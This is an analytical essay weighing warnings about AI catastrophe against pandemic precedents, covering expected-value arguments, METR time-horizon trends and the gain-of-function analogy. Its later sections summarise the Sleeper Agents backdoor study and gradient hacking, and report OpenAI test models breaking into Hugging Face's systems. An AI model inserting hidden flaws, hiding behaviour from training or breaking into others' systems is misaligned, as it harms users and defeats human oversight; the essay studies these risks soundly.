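Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts within two days. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

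The employees' statement does very well on expertise by Clarke and Eddy's standard. Coxon is not the internationally recognised authority they have in mind, but more senior colleagues backed him. Both warnings are weaker on data. The statement contains none, and outsiders can't easily check what Coxon saw inside two companies, so it is hard to take up the challenge to prove him wrong. Some signatories do cite evidence. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, points to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Those tests show that AI can do harm, but not how likely people are to lose control of it.

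The book's rule that Cassandras usually have not predicted a disaster before counts against Amodei, who was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that this history counts in Amodei's favour, because he had no AI company then and so cannot have invented the danger to sell its products. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. I find Alexander's point about 2013 more persuasive than the book's rule, which would disqualify anyone who has worried about the same danger for a long time.

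The 1,324 signatures are weaker evidence than 1,324 independent judgements would be, because the signatories work at a handful of companies, see many of the same results and talk to each other. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, since Alexander says it probably cost him millions of dollars in shares.

Many of the people in charge of AI companies believe these warnings, whereas nobody believed Cassandra's. Amodei signed the July statement. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said after Coxon resigned that he mostly agreed with him, but Amodei still planned to keep developing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation that no company can risk slowing down alone. Clarke and Eddy would call this a diffuse decision. It also closely resembles Crimson Contagion, where officials could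 see the problem but nobody had the authority to deal with it.

### False alarms and the cost of acting

People remember warnings that came true and forget the others. A reader of Clarke's article pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few without deserving any credit.

Public health has also had false alarms. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and US officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a small number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse. Officials had acted early on expert advice, as people now say officials should have done before COVID-19.

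Forecasts of famine failed too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but food production grew faster than the population. Bayesian Investor complains that Clarke and Eddy give such failures little attention. To test their criteria properly, someone would have to score a mixed set of true and false warnings without knowing which were which.

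Selection can also work the other way, because a warning that people heed in time can look like a mistake afterwards. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to repair software that might have misread the new date, and little went wrong, either because the alarm was false or because the repairs worked.

Counting the false alarms lowers the estimated chance that any one warning is right, but a warning that is probably wrong can still be worth heeding. Suppose 1 warning in 20 is right, ignoring it costs $3 trillion (the World Bank figure in Gates's talk), and acting in advance prevents a fifth of that loss, or $600 billion. The 1-in-20 rate and the one-fifth reduction are invented for illustration. Nobody can tell beforehand which warning is right, so governments must act on all 20 or none.

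| Cost of acting on each warning | Cost of acting on all 20 | Loss prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $200 billion | $600 billion | $400 billion better off |
| $30 billion | $600 billion | $600 billion | Break-even |
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | $600 billion | $400 billion worse off |

At $10 billion each, governments waste their money 19 times out of 20 and still come out well ahead. The conclusion flips at $30 billion. In general, acting is worthwhile if

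cost of acting < chance the warning is right × share of the loss that acting prevents × size of the loss.

Acting on a warning can cause harm, as the swine flu vaccine did in 1976, and can reduce public trust, which makes the next alarm harder to raise.

Anyone who applies this reasoning to AI therefore has to specify which action they propose. Developing the tools that the July signatories asked for would probably cost little compared with the possible losses, so even a small chance that they are right could justify it. Halting the most advanced AI for years would mean giving up whatever medicines and economic growth it would have brought, so justifying a halt takes either a higher chance of catastrophe or a larger possible loss.

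If the loss is human extinction, almost any precaution looks worthwhile. This reasoning should make people suspicious, because anyone who predicts the end of the world could use it to demand almost anything. A speaker still has to give evidence that the warning has a real chance of being right and that the proposed action would help.

### A danger with no precedent

History provides some of that evidence for pandemics. Gates could model a new airborne virus on the 1918 flu, and the influenza pandemics since then give a rough idea of how often to expect another pandemic. No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of its probability depend far more on judgement. The extinction estimates given earlier range from roughly 0.4% to 10%. If we replace the 1 in 20 in the example above with 0.4%, the conclusion reverses at $2.4 billion, and if we use 10%, it reverses at $60 billion.

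Clarke treats "it has never happened before" as an excuse, and calls it "first occurrence syndrome". New Orleans had never flooded as badly as it did after Katrina, but van Heerden could model the storm surge and compare it with the levees. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how AI might escape human control. The lack of precedent is a reason to be less confident in every estimate, including the reassuring ones.

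### What COVID-19 implied for a slow AI takeoff

In a 2020 post, Krakovna asks what governments would do if the warnings about AI were true. AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. In a slow takeoff, as the researcher Paul Christiano defines it, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This should give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

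Krakovna argued that institutions had all these advantages with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the epidemic grew in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the disease "just like the flu". She concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

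One commenter thought the comparison too gloomy because most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI allowed several years. People can also decline to build a dangerous AI system, whereas they can't stop new diseases from emerging. These are good objections, but people inside the industry now doubt the conditions they depend on. The July 2026 signatories fear a rapid acceleration, and they say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

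Another commenter replied that institutions could fail even after ample warning, because AI would become a partisan issue and a dangerous system would easily find human allies to resist attempts to control it. The commenter argued that "more competent institutions" would then have to include large democratic reforms, and that if easy ones existed, somebody would already have made them.

Krakovna later pointed out that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", though they knew that early lockdowns work better. But governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. She thought smaller AI disasters might provide that practice. *Five Things* reports that in July 2026, 15 organisations called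 for a federal investigation of a "clear warning shot", in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

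## Saying that AI today is like February 2020

In February 2020, a few people who followed COVID-19 case counts could see that a pandemic was coming, while almost everyone else went to work and booked holidays. People who say that AI today is like February 2020 mean that we are at a similar point with AI. The comparison holds only if something about AI is growing fast, the growth is about to affect ordinary people, and most of them haven't noticed.

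### Shumer's essay and the replies to it

Ezra Klein made this comparison before its best-known version appeared. In *This Changes Everything*, a March 2023 *New York Times* column, he wrote that AI reminded him of the early weeks of COVID-19, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded mad.

Almost three years later, Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) used the same toilet paper example. Shumer, who runs a small company that makes AI writing tools, posted the essay on his website on 9 February and then on X. Fortune ran a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). Shumer opens with "Think back to February 2020" and recalls that the world then changed in about three weeks. He thinks we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

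His evidence is mostly personal. He describes an app to an AI system, leaves for four hours and comes back to finished work that needs no corrections. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and other professionals to have the same experience within one to five years. The longer version also mentions bioweapons and AI that deceives its makers, but the essay is mainly about jobs, so anyone who cites it in support of AI catastrophe risk has to add a further argument.

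The essay spread quickly. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* gives a figure of 33 million views on X, QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) gives 73 million by 12 February, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read all of its nearly 5,000 words will be much lower.

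Shumer told interviewers that he wrote the essay for his parents because he could find nothing both accurate and easy to follow (TBPN Digest, *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay*, 2026). His father is a lawyer who is a few years from retirement and hopes to reach it before AI changes his job. In Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, Shumer says that even a 20% chance of such disruption would justify telling people. That is a reasonable defence of modest precautions such as saving money, which he recommends.

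Many of the replies were about Shumer himself. Wikipedia quotes a Forbes contributor, Paulo Carvao, who thought the essay read at times like a sales pitch for paid AI subscriptions, and Guardian reporters who recalled that Shumer had once announced a "top open-source model" that turned out not to be one. Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, describes reading the essay in bed with a tightening chest and learning about his record only afterwards. His record and motives matter more than usual because so much of the essay depends on taking his word for what happened at work.

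Other critics accepted his claims about the technology but rejected the conclusions he drew from them. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Two replies directly challenged the comparison with COVID-19. One, by the podcast host John Coogan, is about the shape of the curve.

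### Exponential and logistic growth

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and the total doubles every three days. After *t* days the number of cases is

N(t) = 100 × 2^(t/3)

If 100 cases double every three days, there are 102,400 after 30 days. On day 15 there are only 3,200, about 3% of the final figure, so normal life can go on until shortly before an emergency.

The general formula for exponential growth is

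N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

where N₀ is the starting number and r is the growth rate. If the total doubles every d days, then r = 0.693/d, or about 0.23 per day in this example.

No outbreak can keep this up, because it runs out of people to infect. The simplest formula that includes a ceiling, K, is the logistic one:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

Early on, the second term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Without the 1, the formula is almost exactly N₀ × e^(rt), the exponential formula. The table shows both curves for the same outbreak, with a ceiling of 10 million people.

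| Day | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,200 | 3,199 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 101,363 |
| 45 | 3.3 million | 2.5 million |
| 60 | 105 million | 9.1 million |

On day 30 the curves differ by about 1%, which is much less than the error in any real case count. Raising the ceiling from 10 million to 100 million would change that day's logistic figure by less than 1%. So nobody can work out the ceiling from the first month's data. In February 2020 epidemiologists had to estimate it from the size of the population and how the disease spread.

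Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, since there are only 8 billion people to infect. He thinks AI has far more room to grow, but that its effects on daily life will come as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He is right about the mathematics, but this does little to weaken Shumer's argument. The virus did its harm while following a logistic curve, and knowing in February 2020 that cases would eventually level off would have been no comfort. Shumer's comparison depends on whether the harm arrives before growth slows, and nobody knows where the limit is for AI.

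### What the AI trends measure

The trend people cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

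METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth then sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's November 2026 update of the plot, and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

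METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean the time an AI system can work unattended. It adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown. It doesn't fit a logistic curve because, as the table shows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

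The doubling time changes fairly little when other people redo the analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps, so a steady doubling time can hide uneven progress.

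The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, rather than doubling at regular intervals. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November it put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. The scale has no natural zero, so the five-point gain doesn't mean that the model is 3% more capable.

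The same progress can look like a straight line on one scale and repeated doubling on another. On the earthquake magnitude scale, for example, each extra point means ten times as much shaking. A speaker can therefore make AI progress look steady or explosive by choosing the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure solves this problem, because a small gain in a benchmark score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. We can usually use benchmarks to tell which of two models is better, but not by how much.

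A bigger problem for the comparison with February 2020 is that AI capability is less closely tied to harm than case counts are. If cases double and nothing else changes, deaths roughly double a few weeks later. Doubling the length of software task that an AI system can finish has no such fixed effect. The harm depends on who uses the system, what they can access with it, how well others defend themselves and whether the system follows instructions. Harm could stay near zero for years and then jump, or it could fall as people use the same abilities to fix security flaws. METR's curve shows that capability is growing, but anyone who cites it still has to explain how that growth leads to harm.

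### Exponential growth bias

People who make the February 2020 comparison often add that humans are bad at exponentials, and psychologists have good evidence for this. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to extend it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not help.

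In late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies of this bias in how Americans saw the spread of COVID-19, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In the first, participants saw the growth in cases as closer to a straight line than it was, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, participants who were warned about the bias gave higher estimates of the growth and became more supportive of social distancing, so instructions may help more than the 1975 experiments suggested.

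Wording also affects how well people understand exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2021), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele described the same outbreak to people in different ways and asked what slowing it would achieve. Most participants drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. In the outbreak above, lengthening the doubling time from three days to six would leave 3,200 cases after a month, 97% fewer. Participants did better when given doubling times instead of daily growth rates. When participants were asked how much time the measures would gain, instead of how many cases they would prevent, the median answer was correct.

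Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people with no feel for exponential growth find scenarios of very fast AI progress unrealistic and dismiss them. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst of all the themes. But they also attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death and to the theme's lack of any link to people's own lives, and the test can't separate the three explanations.

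In experiments like the 1975 one, the researchers choose the growth rule, so there is a right answer, but people disagree about which rule AI follows. If a quantity is doubling at a steady rate, we should distrust a gut feeling that it will stay small, but the bias gives us no reason to think that AI's dangers are doubling or that the doubling will last. Nor does it show that a particular sceptic is biased. Coogan, for example, writes about exponential curves at length and expects bottlenecks. People who know about the bias can also extend a curve too far. In the table, anyone who trusted the exponential formula until day 60 would have predicted more than 11 times too many cases.

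### How an outbreak differs from AI progress

Unlike a virus, which spreads if nobody acts, AI improves only if people build the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide to train the next model. Pavón makes a similar point about AI's effects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. He writes that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, liability rules and slow purchasing departments.

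This difference is shrinking, because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. AI speeding up its own development is the closest thing in AI to infections causing more infections. But the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and people still decide whether to slow down.

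The timescales also differ. A wave of infection usually peaks within weeks or months, and in February 2020 the useful precautions were simple and urgent for nearly everybody. Shumer predicts effects over years, and expects them to reach some people much sooner than others. Coogan points out that surgical patients still want a human to operate. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID" because people who do hands-on work in person have the least to worry about.

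Naming a month also makes a prediction that people can check. If February 2026 had been like February 2020 in its timing, daily life would have changed beyond recognition by the middle of March, but it hadn't. Shumer can reply that he was describing a mood and gave his timescale separately, but then the comparison can't help anyone judge how soon to act. In March 2023, Klein had already compared AI to the early weeks of COVID-19. Three years after February 2020, the virus had come in several waves and most countries had dropped their restrictions. If people can make the same comparison every few years, whatever happens in between, it can't be evidence that the emergency is weeks away.

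### Shumer's predictions and the record to December 2026

In the longer version of the essay, Shumer starts from the time horizon of nearly five hours that METR measured in November 2025 and extends the trend. He expects AI to work independently for days within a year, weeks within two and a month within three. His arithmetic for the first year is sound, since a seven-month doubling time gives about 22 hours by February 2027 and a four-month one gives about 67, or roughly three to eight working days. But he treats the horizon as time AI spends working alone, which METR warns is a misreading.

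The record supports him on software tasks that are easy to check. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also supports his view ("SWE" means software engineering).

Horizons measured on ordinary work are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured and 41 times longer than Google's. His ratios imply that OpenAI's was only about 12 minutes. Critics told Naam that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead, and that the internal data may include impossible tasks, but these objections would have to explain a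 33- to 41-fold gap.

Shumer's boldest claim was that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. As a general rule, this was wrong. The six months ended in August, and in November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tried six models on its own staff's tasks and none had met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

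Shumer's predictions about jobs are harder to judge. He wrote that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026 but would take time to spread through the economy, so low unemployment doesn't refute him. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). There are signs of trouble for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Shumer also repeated Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If the five years start from Shumer's essay, that prediction can't be proved wrong until February 2031.

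## Describing AI development as gain-of-function research

People who call AI development gain-of-function research mean that AI companies, like some virologists, deliberately make something more dangerous than what existed before and trust their own precautions to contain it. The analogy compares how the danger arises, so each part of the danger in virology needs a counterpart in AI. Scientists have argued since 2011 about whether the riskiest gain-of-function experiments are worth doing, and they still don't agree on which experiments the term covers.

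### The bird flu experiments of 2011

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and has never spread efficiently between them. The World Health Organization counts 964 confirmed human cases since 2003, 466 of them fatal. In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it could travel through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported both teams.

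The virologists wanted to know whether bird flu could make this jump, and which genetic changes would allow it. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, explains that monitoring wild viruses could not have answered these questions, because a laboratory can read the genes of every sample it receives and still not know which changes are cause for concern. Fouchier's team also found that an existing antiviral drug still worked on the altered virus, and that antibodies raised by existing vaccines still recognised it. According to OPB's *Virologists defend their science as officials eye more oversight of risky experiments* (2023), defenders of the work added that viruses mutate in nature all the time, which is how pandemic strains emerge.

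Critics feared an accident, but at first they worried more that the published papers might serve as a blueprint for a weapon. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the federal biosecurity advisory panel first recommended leaving out the exact mutations, then changed its mind and supported publishing revised papers. David Relman, a microbiologist on the panel, still thought the risk was too high. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who in 2021 begged scientists to stop looking for or making viruses that could cause a pandemic, was also more afraid of the instructions getting out than of the virus.

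Others doubted the benefits. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch came to question the research while preparing a lecture on a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread worldwide. The virus carried a mutation that had crippled a common flu strain when virologists studied it in the laboratory. If a mutation can weaken one strain but not another, a list of mutations to watch for is less useful than it sounds.

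### Six rewrites in thirteen years

Broadly defined, gain-of-function research includes much routine biology. Scientists use the methods to learn how germs become resistant to drugs, to develop vaccines and to make viruses that attack cancer cells. In Undark magazine's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), the virologist Angela Rasmussen says that such everyday uses carry no risk of causing a pandemic. Schulich Medicine & Dentistry's *Western researchers join the call for rational discourse* points out that the same techniques can also weaken a virus.

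Officials first called the ferret experiments "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. NIH began calling them "gain-of-function research" in late 2012. A virologist who criticises such research complains in Biosafety Now's *Deconstructing the Portrait* that this replaced a worrying name with a positive-sounding one. By Gounder's count, the United States has since redefined the term six times in thirteen years.

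| Date | Official term | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Gain-of-function research | Bird flu experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's |
| October 2014 | Gain-of-function research | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air |
| May 2016 | Gain-of-function research of concern | The small subset risky enough to need extra oversight |
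| January 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Germs that a laboratory has made likely both to spread easily and to cause serious illness |
| May 2024 | Pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Germs made more transmissible, more harmful or better at defeating existing immunity (replaced before it took effect) |
| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible |
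| July 2026 | Dangerous, and "potential" dangerous, gain-of-function research | The first gets no federal money, and the second needs outside review |

Gain-of-function research is hard to define partly because the definition has to apply before anyone does the experiment. The virologist Felicia Goodrum argues in U.S. Right to Know's *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal* that sorting research into "risky" and "not risky" is a mistake because a committee can't fully predict what a changed virus will do. NIH once tried to get round this by requiring scientists on a coronavirus grant to report back if an engineered virus turned out to be ten times more pathogenic. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, cites the same grant as an example of lax oversight. In ASBMB's *Gain of function research*, a researcher says "No one knows exactly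 what counts as gain-of-function", and so people disagree about what needs oversight.

Anyone who applies the label to AI therefore has to say which meaning they intend. On the broad meaning, every improvement to an AI system counts, so the label doesn't indicate danger. The narrow meaning requires an AI counterpart to "more transmissible or more deadly", and people on AI safety forums have tried to supply one. One suggestion is to reserve the label for abilities that nobody sane would want an AI system to have, such as detecting whether it is being tested or is in real use. Another is to name particular dangerous functions, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The second idea is more practical, but security teams want that ability so they can fix the flaws.

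### Training ever more capable models

Each new generation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has abilities the previous one lacked. This fits the broad meaning of gain of function, but that meaning also covers altering a virus to improve vaccine yields.

Whether AI development fits the narrow meaning of gain-of-function research depends on whether the developer's purpose matters. Fouchier and Kawaoka set out to give a virus one dangerous trait. AI companies train models to be useful for many tasks, and many of the dangerous abilities come along with the useful ones. If only experiments that aim at danger count, most training falls outside the definition.

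The 2014 wording on gain-of-function research covered what researchers could reasonably expect to happen, whatever their aim. By late August 2026, 1,370 employees of AI companies had signed the July statement about losing control of AI. Companies whose staff warn of this can hardly call it unforeseeable. By the 2014 standard, the gain-of-function label fits the training of the most capable models fairly well, and it fits best when a company trains a model specifically for a task such as breaking into computers.

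NIH's tenfold condition relies on a kind of comparison that AI developers cannot yet make. Virologists can measure how much more harmful an altered virus has become by testing it and its unaltered parent in the same animals. AI benchmark scores are not equivalent, because they measure ability rather than harm.

### Producing a dangerous trait in order to study it

Some AI researchers deliberately give a model a dangerous trait to study it. They call the result a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted after standard safety training.

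This work closely resembles the ferret experiments. In both cases, researchers deliberately create the trait to learn whether it is possible, what its warning signs are and whether existing remedies work. Hubinger's team tested safety training for much the same reason that Fouchier's team tested an antiviral drug.

The forum post *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* considers, but does not yet endorse, training a component that performs "gradient hacking", a hypothetical failure in which a model manipulates its own training. If researchers learned how large a model has to be before the behaviour appears, regulators would have something concrete to work with. But someone could publish the component, making it easier for a malicious person to turn a harmless system into a dangerous one, and researchers might take risks for money or prestige, as they might in biology. The author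 thinks accidents are less likely than with viruses, because a person would have to insert the component into another model deliberately.

That last argument works for a component stored in a file, but it is much weaker for a complete model that can run programs and use the internet. For example, nobody decided to let out the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

A stronger reason to treat model organisms differently is that most of them are weak. People feared that the altered bird flu might be worse than anything circulating in humans. A small model that inserts security flaws is far less capable than the models the public already uses, so its escape would add little to the danger. The main objection to the ferret experiments therefore doesn't apply, at least while researchers use only weak models.

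Researchers have a reason not to stick to small models. Lipsitch's point about the flu mutation applies here too: a trait that behaves one way in a small model may behave differently in a large one, or may never arise there unless someone puts it in. To get results that hold for frontier models, researchers need models closer to the frontier, but the closer they get, the more their experiments resemble the virology experiments that critics want to stop. Publishing such work is also risky because developers train new models on text and code from the web, so a description of the bad behaviour could end up in the training data.

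### Using AI to build stronger AI

AI already does some of the work of improving AI, and virology has no counterpart to this. Viruses evolve, but a more transmissible flu virus doesn't help a virologist design its successor.

The gain-of-function label fits the result of AI development, a more capable system, but not its distinctive process, in which people may do less and less of the checking. In a virology laboratory, humans plan every experiment, and a regulator can review the plans one at a time. Such review would work badly if AI systems planned and ran thousands of experiments, so the label may make AI development sound easier to supervise than it is.

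Outsiders have begun to examine how well companies understand this risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on unpublished material from the company and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but Anthropic has since released more capable models.

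### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who now directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, tried to put a number on the danger of experiments like the 2011 ones in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their calculation multiplies three terms:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

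The first term came from US records of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four grades of precaution. They had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The second term, the chance that one infected worker would set off a pandemic, came from models of flu outbreaks and ranged from 5% to 60%. The third term was based on the share of the world that flu pandemics usually infect, roughly a third, and the assumption that between 1% and 60% of those people would die.

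| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | About 0.1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | About 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The high estimate probably overstates how deadly the virus would be. The WHO figures, which imply that nearly half of patients die, include only laboratory-confirmed cases, and most of those patients were ill enough to be in hospital. Gounder notes that the 45 Americans who had caught bird flu from animals by October 2024 all had mild illness. In Fouchier's experiment, none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died, although the results may not hold for people. But even with a fatality rate of only 1%, the expected toll would be 2,000 to 20,000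 deaths for every year one laboratory did the work. Few benefits could justify that, especially if safer methods could provide some of the same benefits.

In a 2015 rebuttal, Fouchier argued that accident records from many different laboratories are a poor guide to the risk at his own, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs on hand. Accounting for these precautions, he calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

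He was right that a well-run laboratory can be safer than average. But 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and nobody has the data to support such a figure. Reaching it requires multiplying many low chances of failure and assuming that the precautions rarely fail together, but careless staff or a badly run building could weaken several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two sides disagreed by a factor of at least 3 million, even though the field had decades of accident records.

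For AI, nobody has measured any of the terms.

| Term | Evidence for bird flu | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One laboratory-year | No agreed unit. It could be a training run, a year of one company's work or a million hours of use |
| Chance of an accident | Infections reported by laboratories | Incidents that companies have disclosed, with no complete count and no total amount of work to divide it by |
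| Chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe | Models of flu outbreaks | No past catastrophe and no tested model |
| Deaths | Past flu pandemics | Anything from none to everyone |

The third row, the probability that an escape leads to the worst outcome, weakens the comparison most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI development produces one serious escape a year and that the worst outcome is a billion deaths. If one escape in a million leads to that outcome, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If one in a thousand does, it is a million, and we have no evidence about which is closer to the truth. The estimates of extinction risk quoted earlier don't supply the missing probability, because nobody calculated them from measured quantities.

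A speaker can apply Lipsitch and Inglesby's method to AI, though not their numbers, to identify which facts to collect first. Developers could start keeping a complete record of incidents now, and that record would supply the second row of the table.

### Benefits and outside oversight

The biggest difference in AI's favour is how useful its products are. Hardly anyone outside research has a use for a more transmissible bird flu virus. If scientists stopped making one, they would lose some knowledge about which mutations to watch for, though Undark reports that some experts doubt such experiments help with disease surveillance at all. When the US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014, NIH sent letters to 14 universities, whereas more than a billion people use AI models for work, study, medical questions and much else.

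This difference undermines the argument that governments should ban AI development because they restrict gain-of-function research. The case against the ferret experiments depends heavily on their benefits being small, and a much larger benefit could outweigh the same risk. A new model may still not be worth its risk, however. If companies stopped training stronger models, people would keep the ones they have and lose only the improvements, so the fair comparison is between the next model's extra benefit and its extra danger.

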